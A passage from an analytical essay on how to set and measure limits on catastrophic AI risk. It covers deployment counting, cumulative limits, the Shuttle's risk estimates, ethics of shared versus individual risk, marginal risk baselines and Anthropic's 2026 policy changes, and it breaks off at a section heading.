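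A constant risk of 1.05% a year would produce the same total, but she thinks the true rate is either zero or more than six times as high. After ten safe years, she should therefore put the risk over the next ten at about 5.6%, rather than the 10% implied by a constant 1.05% rate.

Safety tests can lower an estimate in the same way. In one of Bostrom's models, the risk from a system is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. A system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r. Without any improvements to the system between tests, one pass would lower the average to about 20%, and a second would lower it to about 12%, because the most dangerous systems rarely pass. Bostrom points out that tests like these are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

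These calculations assume that the hazard stays the same or that the tests cover the system being assessed. Ten safe years with weak systems would provide much less evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

### Counting deployments

The risk per deployment also depends on how many deployments there are, and there is no standard way to count them. A developer might use a new model internally for two months, offer it to selected customers, release it to the public and then update it every few weeks. Other companies might adapt it for their own products, and thousands of copies might run at once. All of this could count as one deployment, dozens, or many thousands.

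Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on where to draw the boundaries of systems that combine parts from several suppliers, and no standard way to list what such a system depends on. They also note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal deployment than about public releases.

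California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires some reports per deployment and others on a schedule. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. For internal use, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The law's transparency rule leaves open when a modification is substantial. If a developer judges each change on its own, many small changes could produce a very different model without a new report.

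Anthropic also assesses the risk of its public models by period. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all the company's public models and any internal ones that could pose significant further risks. The company can then assess their combined risk without deciding how many deployments they count as.

The best unit for dividing a total risk depends on how the harm would happen. If training has left a hidden flaw in a model, every copy has the same flaw, so the trained model is a better unit than the copy. The risk of a model being stolen grows with the time it spends in storage. The risk of misuse depends more on how many people have access and how often they try to do harm. The same model can pose all these risks, so no single unit will suit all of them.

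For misuse, Anterola and colleagues avoid counting deployments by estimating harm per year:

expected annual harm = attacks per year × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then multiply the result by a factor for the type of access. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, and lower if access is restricted. It can be higher if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. A developer can't lower this estimate by describing one release as ten separate releases.

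Annual figures are also easier to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If estimates of actual harm show no such increase from one year to the next, researchers know to review the model. This check works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but not for a catastrophe that would be unlikely in any given year even if the estimate were right.

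A limit on single incidents can miss harm that is large over a year. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a $1 billion threshold for property damage from "a single incident". Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access from April 2026 to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause an extra $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. Nearly three quarters of this would come from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, mostly in attacks far too small to meet the legal definition. To bring the annual total below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

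The dollar amounts are very uncertain. The researchers chose many of the inputs for illustration, and they left out the help AI gives defenders. But the gap between an annual total and a limit per incident doesn't depend on the exact amounts.

### Limits on the total

Limiting the risk of each deployment doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a regulator allows a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per deployment, and a developer has a new model with an estimated risk of 5 in 10,000. The developer can't release the model all at once, but it can release the same improvements as five updates that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000. Every update passes, and the total risk is still 5 in 10,000.

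A company that updates its products often could do this without meaning to get around the rule. If it released a hundred updates a year, each at the limit and with independent risks, the total risk would be about 1% a year and 9.5% over ten years. That is close to the 10% forecast, though no single update would have broken the rule.

The growth is harder to notice if developers assess only the risk each new version adds. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with different baselines, including their own previous models and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps moving. If each update could add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk, twenty updates could add 20 in 10,000, an increase that comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal.

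Under an annual limit, a developer gains nothing by splitting a release, because all of a year's deployments share one allowance. The Concorde calculation similarly set one total for all of an aircraft's failure conditions. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten equally risky deployments could each have a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and a hundred could each have about 1 in 100,000. But the allowance resets each year, so risk still accumulates. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the total reaches about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a hundred.

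A cumulative limit would cap the total risk over a longer period, such as ten years. After each deployment, the developer would subtract that deployment's estimated risk from the remaining allowance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar total risk budget, divided among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models. Its method continually estimates how much of the budget each is using. But it compares the budget with the risk at each moment, so a system could stay just below the limit for years while the accumulated risk kept growing. To apply a cumulative limit, the developer would also have to keep a running total.

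The deductions would have to account for causes of failure that deployments share. If the whole risk of 500 similar deployments comes from one possible flaw, deducting that risk for each deployment would count the same risk 500 times. The developer should deduct only the risk that each deployment adds, given that the earlier ones went well.

If a developer could restore its allowance after every deployment that turned out to be harmless, it would in effect have only a limit per deployment, and the total risk could again grow without end. A limit on the total therefore has to keep counting the risk of earlier deployments, even though a developer that had used up most of its allowance might rightly object that a risk that has passed can't cause a catastrophe later.

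## Ex ante and ex post risk

People who write about risk use "ex ante" (beforehand) and "ex post" (afterwards) for two unrelated distinctions. In the first, which concerns evidence, an ex ante risk is the risk as someone judges it before a decision, and an ex post assessment is made once later evidence or the outcome is known. In the second, which concerns ethics, an ex ante view evaluates the prospects that a choice gives each person, while an ex post view evaluates the outcomes that people would end up with. A philosopher who takes the ex post view still judges the choice in advance, without hindsight.

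A limit on acceptable risk has to apply to the risk as judged before deployment, because once a deployment is over, it has either caused a catastrophe or not. Later assessments can still reveal how wrong the earlier judgement was.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight. Before the accident, NASA's managers had put the chance of such a loss at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers had put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident, that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

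NASA later used the knowledge gained from 30 years of flights to recalculate the shuttle's risk at earlier dates (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of NASA's analysis that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen.

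| Source of the figure | When | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | Before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers | Before Challenger | Roughly 1 in 100 |
| NASA's recalculation for the early flights | 2011 | 1 in 9 to 1 in 12 |
| NASA's estimate for the last flights | 2011 | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses | 1981–2011 | 2 in 135 |

The actual loss rate is consistent with the recalculation because it averages a dangerous early period with a safer later one. NASA was also lucky. With a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, it had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss.

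Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted then, mainly because of dangers that the two accidents later revealed. If the real risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would have produced about 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but this excuses only a small part of the managers' error.

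Other technologies also proved riskier than first estimated. The first full study of reactor safety predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, and the world had three in about 15,000. The initial risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about ten times the risk from known dangers. Benjamin and colleagues therefore want operators to leave a margin between their estimate and the limit. If the real risk could be five times the estimate, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require an estimate of 1 in 5,000 or less. Their multipliers come largely from programmes that had accidents, so they may be too high for technology in general. AI has no comparable history from which to choose a multiplier.

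### A safeguard that was switched off

The Shuttle estimate changed because accidents exposed dangers in the design. An estimate can also change because the assessor was wrong about her own precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic considered whether individuals or small groups with limited resources could use its models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In August, it changed the February rating to "low".

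Anthropic had discovered that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access during that time. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

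Anthropic then had a model search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clear case of misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, but said that finding it made it more likely that others existed. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls the gap "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

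That is the right way to judge the February rating. It assumed a safeguard that was partly missing, and it would have been just as mistaken if nobody had found out. Unlike some of the Shuttle's surprises, the error was avoidable, because Anthropic could have checked in February whether its filters were on. Outsiders can't tell how large the correction was because, as thezvi notes, "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions.

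### Why a harmless outcome proves little

Whether a risk was acceptable depends on the evidence the decision-maker had, or should have gathered, and on what she stood to gain. A person who drives home drunk and arrives safely hasn't shown that the drive was safe enough. Likewise, if a rocket launch meets every limit and still kills somebody, the death alone doesn't show that the regulator was wrong to allow it.

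Feynman found that NASA had treated good outcomes as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, though they were not designed to erode. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in tests, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge still stands. He also compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot doesn't make the next one safer. In support of this criticism, Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

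A safe outcome provides some evidence about the risk, but usually much less than a disaster does. Suppose an assessor thinks that a rocket is equally likely to have a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each flight. One safe flight should lower her probability for the higher risk from 50% to about 47%. After 24 safe flights, it should be about 7%. If the 25th flight fails, that probability should jump to more than 99%.

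Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record can establish. After n independent deployments without a disaster, the 95% upper bound is the risk per deployment, p, at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

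| Deployments without disaster | 95% upper bound on the risk of each |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Five hundred safe deployments can't rule out a risk of 0.6% per deployment. That is almost 30 times the risk of 2.1 in 10,000 that would add up to 10% over 500 independent deployments. At 50 deployments a year, supporting a claim of 1 in a million per deployment from the safety record alone would take 60,000 years. For the Shuttle, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 11.7% on the risk per flight after 24 safe flights, so that record was compatible with the risk of 1 in 12 that NASA later estimated.

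The upper bound is not an estimate of the risk, which might be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can produce paradoxes. For instance, a side effect that one patient in 500 suffered has an observed frequency of 0.2%, while one that none of the 500 suffered could be assigned a frequency of 0.6%.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a disaster. That is reasonable for an explosion, but not for a model that quietly corrupts its successor's training. It further assumes that the deployments are independent and equally risky. If 500 copies of a model share a hidden flaw that only a rare situation would trigger, and none has encountered that situation, their record is little evidence of what would happen if one did.

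### Nobody sees a record that includes extinction

Even a long record of survival is hard to interpret when the risk is extinction. If 1,000 worlds each made 500 deployments, and every deployment had a 0.6% risk of killing everybody, only about 49 worlds would survive, and the people in all 49 would look back on a record with no extinction. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* calls this an observation selection effect, because observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

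*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how far this could mislead people. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact happened at some time in the past, and Q the chance that observers would exist today if it did. If there was no catastrophe, observers exist for certain. The probability that those observers find a catastrophe in their past is

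PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Observers who took their own history as typical would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the method fails completely for extinction.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that the risk was low. Some argue that it is, because safer worlds are more likely to survive. Others reply that it can't be, because nobody could have observed the alternative. A forecaster who lowers her estimate of extinction risk after ten safe years is accepting the first argument. Both sides can learn from near misses and smaller accidents, because people survive to count them, which is another reason to take warning signs like an eroded seal seriously.

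*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids the problem for natural disasters by using the date of Earth's formation. If planet-destroying disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. This gives an upper limit on the rate of such natural disasters, but not on the rate of disasters caused by a newly invented technology.

### One in a million for each person, or for everyone

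The ethical distinction matters when two choices give each person the same risk but would produce different outcomes. In a world of 8 billion people, a policy of separate risks gives each person an independent 1 in a million chance of being killed, while a policy of shared risk carries a 1 in a million chance that everyone dies.

| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
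| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely result | Between 7,800 and 8,200 deaths | No deaths |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance of extinction | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

A limit of 1 in a million on individual risk would allow both policies. A limit on expected deaths would also treat them alike. For example, the American limit for rocket launches is 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches, and it would forbid both policies because they exceed it by a factor of 80 million. Only a limit on societal risk can allow one policy and forbid the other.

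In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support treating the policies alike. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) summarises its two main premises. The first is that society's choices should follow expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Together, these premises imply that society should maximise a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities. If people care only about their own survival and everyone has the same weight, this sum is the same for separate and shared risks.

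### Diamond and Keeney on fairness

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's sum ignores fairness. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, need the same drug and there is only one dose. A doctor can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. One patient gets the drug either way, so the sum of expected utilities is the same, but Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives Bob a chance.

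Critics replied that his view leads to inconsistency. If Ann wins the toss, the doctor again faces a choice between giving Ann the drug and tossing a coin, so she should apparently toss again, and keep tossing forever. *Assessing risky social situations* cites Epstein and Segal's 1992 answer that the doctor can take the past into account, including the fact that Bob has already had his chance.

Diamond's objection supports limits on individual risk, because these limits stop a regulator from placing a whole society's risk on the few people who live next to a plant. It gives no reason to be stricter about extinction, because separate and shared risks both give everyone an equal chance and so are equally fair in Diamond's sense.

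The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a preference for spreading risk equally can even conflict with a wish to avoid catastrophes. He assumed that society follows expected utility theory and cares only about how many people die. Suppose society can let one person die for certain, or give two people an independent 50% chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the equal risks produce no deaths a quarter of the time, one death half the time, and two deaths a quarter of the time. Let D(k) stand for how bad k deaths are, with D(0) = 0. Someone who prefers the equal risks must believe that

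½ D(1) + ¼ D(2) < D(1), and therefore D(2) < 2 × D(1)

so that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Repeating the argument with other deaths in the background shows that each further death must add less than the one before. Eight billion deaths would then be less than a million times as bad as 8,000. A regulator who reasoned this way would have to prefer the shared risk of extinction to the separate risks, which is the opposite of catastrophe avoidance.

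Diamond could escape this result by rejecting Keeney's assumption that only the number of deaths matters, since he thinks people's chances matter too. But a regulator who gives each extra death less weight can't also use the number of people extinction would kill to justify a special limit on it, and would have to appeal to something else that extinction destroys.

### Frick's case for prospects

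In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time and don't add up many small ones to outweigh a large one. Scanlon at first based these complaints on how people would actually fare. That makes ordinary activities such as air travel hard to justify, because flights will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no single passenger's convenience matters as much as that person's life.

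Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an ex ante version of contractualism, which discounts each person's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to them. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Every parent could reasonably choose the second vaccine for her own child, so Frick thinks a government may choose it for all of them, though about 1,000 children will die.

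The main difficulty is that what a government may do depends on whether it knows who the victims will be. If doctors knew which 1,000 children the vaccine would fail to protect, those children would have a decisive complaint, even though the number of deaths would be the same. Frick accepts this difference, arguing that a policy has to be justifiable to each person on the evidence available about her, but critics find it odd.

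On Frick's view, an individual-risk limit would apply to extinction risk almost unchanged. If the benefits to each person justify a separate 1 in a million risk to her life, they also justify a 1 in a million risk that everyone dies together, since her own chance of death is the same. She might have a further complaint about the shared risk if she wants her work or her culture to outlast her, but people who will never be born can't complain. Frick has argued elsewhere that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, so a defender of his approach could have reasons for a stricter limit that don't depend on anyone's complaint.

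### The reply from outcomes

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. They discuss an American health panel's 2009 decision about whether to recommend a mammogram programme. Such decisions can require choosing between a slightly better prospect for everybody and a much better outcome for the few who will end up worst off. In their view, if a decision-maker knows that she would choose a particular option with full information, whatever that information turned out to be, she should choose it now.

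Ex post evaluation can rule out separate risks that an individual-risk limit allows. Suppose a policy exposes each of 8 billion people to a 1 in a million risk of death and gives each a small benefit worth slightly more to them than avoiding that risk. The regulator knows that about 8,000 people will die, but not which ones. Suppose also that she gives enough priority to the worst off that, if she knew their names, she would refuse to sacrifice them for small benefits to others, whoever they were. Then she should refuse now, even though the policy improves everyone's prospects.

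The same principle doesn't give an answer for the shared risk. With full information, the regulator would go ahead if she learned that nobody would die and stop if she learned that everyone would. No option is best in both cases, so she has to weigh the cases by their probability.

*Assessing risky social situations* develops an ex post method for doing this. For each possible outcome, the regulator finds the "equal level", the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. She then averages these levels, weighted by probability. For example, if a living person scores 1 and a dead person scores 0, she could find the equal level by averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result, which penalises inequality. Under separate risks, 0.999999 of the population survives, so the equal level is 0.999999², or about 0.999998. Under the shared risk,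 the equal level is 1 if everyone lives and 0 if everyone dies, for an average of 0.999999.

By this measure, the loss from separate risks is twice the loss from the shared risk, because 8,000 deaths among survivors create inequality and extinction does not. The outcome-based view can therefore be stricter about scattered deaths than an individual-risk limit and still rank a shared risk of extinction as better than separate risks, as long as it counts only people alive today.

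### Future generations

The strongest reason to treat the shared risk as worse is that extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Eight thousand separate deaths would have little effect on how many people live in future centuries. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, 100 people will be born for each person now alive. Extinction would then cut short 8 billion lives and prevent another 800 billion. If all these lives count equally, a 1 in a million risk of extinction has an expected loss of 808,000 lives instead of 8,000. To bring the expected loss back to 8,000, the limit on extinction risk would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

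That figure depends almost entirely on a guess about how many people will live in the future. If there were 10,000 future people for each person alive today, it would be about 1 in 10 billion. It also depends on whether preventing a life is a loss comparable to ending one. Many philosophers deny that it is, because nobody exists to suffer the loss.

In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey extend their theory to people who may or may not exist. They combine a person's final well-being with her expected well-being if she exists, and they want to distribute this combination equally. But they restrict the theory to choices that affect who will exist but not how many people will, so it doesn't cover extinction.

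Someone who gives no weight to lives that never begin can still want a stricter limit for extinction than for scattered deaths. She may value humanity's survival in itself, as Frick does, or care about what people now alive hope to pass on. Neither reason determines how much stricter the limit should be, so she would have to choose that herself.

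## Total risk and one developer's contribution

A forecast such as Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" covers AI from every developer, but each developer decides only about its own systems. A company can agree with the forecast and still believe that it contributes very little to the total risk. That belief may be true, false or misleading, depending on how the company measures its contribution.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, the difference from a baseline such as a world without the model. If the chance of a major cyberattack this year is 3% with a new model and 2% without it, the absolute risk is 3% and the marginal risk is 1 percentage point. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because an assessor can often tell that a model makes an attack easier without knowing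 how likely the attack already was.

### Contributions that don't add up

Suppose five developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that systems made this way would kill everyone. Any one of the five deployments would be enough to cause this outcome, so it is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs. If one developer stops and the other four continue, the risk is still 10%. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and the five contributions add up to zero even though the total risk is 10%.

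Developers' contributions can also add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if two developers both release their systems and no chance otherwise, perhaps because an attacker would need one system to find a software flaw and the other to exploit it. Either developer could remove the whole risk by not releasing its system, so each contributes 10%, and the contributions sum to 20%.

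The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total into shares that always add up to it. Each developer's share is the amount by which the risk rises when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the developers could join one at a time. If any one of five developers would be enough to create the full 10% risk, the first to join adds 10 percentage points and the rest add nothing. Each is first in a fifth of the orders, so its share is 2 points. If the risk arises only when two developers' systems are both present, the second to join adds all 10 points, and each share is 5 points.

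| Case | Total risk | Fall in risk if one developer stops | Sum of those falls | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, any one enough | 10% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Five developers, independent risks | 10% | 1.9 points | 9.6 points | 2% |
| Two developers, both needed | 10% | 10 points | 20 points | 5% |

Marginal contributions add up to roughly the total risk only in the middle row, where the risks are small and independent. AI developers use similar technology, so their systems could fail from a common cause, which would put their risks closer to the top row.

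The blog post *marginal risk is bs* at first assumed that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter gave a counterexample in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, though its Shapley share is almost 30 percentage points.

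### Parfit on shares and differences

A Shapley share is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it can be a bad guide to action. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. One of them could leave and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to take her place. Her share is 25 lives if she stays and ten if she leaves, but she should leave because the miners will be saved either way. Similarly, a developer with a 2% share can't assume that stopping would lower the risk by 2 points.

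Parfit also argued against counting only the difference that one act makes. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, so counting this way leads to the absurd conclusion that neither harmed him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he limited the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

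In the first case above, that group consists of all five developers. None of them can excuse itself by pointing out that its marginal contribution is zero. A sixth developer with a harmless system would not belong to the group.

Some courts reason similarly. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because they drop the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Koessler and colleagues suggest the but-for test as a minimum for deciding which harms count towards an AI developer's risk limit. If the test were applied to each of the five developers separately, none of the 10% would count towards any developer's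 limit.

Parfit's principle doesn't show that a developer would do any good by stopping alone. That depends on the developer's marginal contribution to the risk. The group's total shows what all the developers could achieve by stopping together.

### When a developer lowers the total

A marginal contribution to risk can be negative. Another commenter on *marginal risk is bs* objected that people who work at AI companies for safety reasons think their work improves the odds of a good future, and don't argue that they add only a little risk.

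Suppose rival developers pose a total risk of 10%. A new company's own systems add 1 percentage point, but its safety research cuts the rivals' risk by a fifth, to 8%. The total falls to 9%, so the company's contribution is −1 point. Now suppose that competition from the company also makes the rivals hurry, which alone would raise their risk to 12.5%. The research still cuts that risk by a fifth, to 10%, and the company's own systems still add 1 point. The total is now 11%, so the company's contribution is +1 point.

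A company that claims to reduce total risk would need evidence that rivals adopted its safety work, that they would not have done the same without it, and that the work made their systems safer. It would also need to estimate how much its presence sped up the race. That estimate is probably the hardest to get, since nobody can observe the industry without the company in it.

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, offered some evidence that it had influenced other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version in September 2023, and some companies have since introduced comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example mattered, but the British government was also recommending such policies in 2023. Adopting a policy doesn't necessarily lower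 risk, and none of this evidence bears on whether Anthropic's models led its rivals to develop AI faster.

### Choosing a baseline

The same release can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline. Suppose the annual chance of a major biological attack would be 0.1% without AI and is 0.5% with the models now available. A new model would raise it to 0.7%. A rival is about to release a similar model that would raise it to 0.68% on its own. With both models released, the risk would still be 0.7%.

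| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 0.6 points |
| Rivals' current models only | 0.45% | 0.25 points |
| All current models, including the developer's own | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| All current models and the rival's expected model | 0.68% | 0.02 points |

Under a limit of 0.2 points, the same model fails on the first two baselines, barely passes on the third and passes easily on the fourth.

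A baseline without AI stays fixed, so it shows how much danger AI has added in total. It can't show whether one more release matters when similar models are already in use. It also works only for dangers that existed before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses historical rates of cyberattacks as a baseline but notes that loss of control over AI has no historical rate to use. For that danger, the marginal risk compared with a world without AI is the whole risk.

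Current models are a more natural baseline for a decision about one release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an openly downloadable model adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools. But a comparison made at release can miss later harm, because users can retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

The models that rivals are expected to release are the most troublesome baseline, since the developer has to predict what its competitors will do. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies would each release a dangerous model only if the other was about to. If both expect a release, both go ahead and their forecasts prove correct, even though neither would have released its model without that expectation.

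Koessler and colleagues want companies to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, whatever the baseline. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and doubling a tiny risk may matter less than increasing a large one by 10%.

### How a moving baseline hides the total

Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of a catastrophe, measured against the models already available. If developers make twenty releases that each add 0.1 points, every release stays within the limit, but the annual risk rises by 2 points. If the regulator measured the increase against a fixed baseline instead, the third release would break the limit by bringing the total increase to 0.3 points.

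Limiting each company's cumulative contribution might not help much. If the twenty releases came from five developers, each would have added only 0.4 points.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing new models with existing ones can be useful, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. It calls repeated comparison with the previous release a "slippery slope" for openly downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

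Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed their safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. In an Oxford-led review from 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers also compare a model with human performance. They conclude that the lack of a shared baseline and the practice of benchmarking against competitors could together create a false sense of safety. Established safety-critical industries, by contrast, mostly use criteria fixed in advance to judge the risk that remains after safeguards.

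European transport regulators use a comparative rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But a new train often replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls, whereas a new AI model is often added to those already in use. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

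### Anthropic's change of policy

By its own later account, Anthropic had promised to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It dropped that promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

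The old promise was weaker than it sounds here. According to GovAI, the 2023 version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and said it would press the US government to act.

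Version 3.0 therefore mainly changed Anthropic's default plan for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals fell short, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, though it did not weaken its existing safeguards.

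For models that could help make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, but it recommends that the industry as a whole make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that recommendation would probably require security close to level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND. GovAI describes level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

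Anthropic gave practical reasons for the change. Its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and this uncertainty made it harder to argue that others should act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had called the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible".

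The policy, now at version 3.4, has special rules for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because its own addition is small, its risk report must:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors
- explain how that comparison affected the risk assessment
- set out the benefits of keeping its models in use or building more capable ones
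- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

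These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but Anthropic still decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the argument's role is major. Its definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, and critics often dispute whether those risks are unavoidable.

GovAI was still fairly positive. If Anthropic had kept both its pause commitment and the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI thought it better to admit the constraint than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honour.

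### What other companies' clauses allow

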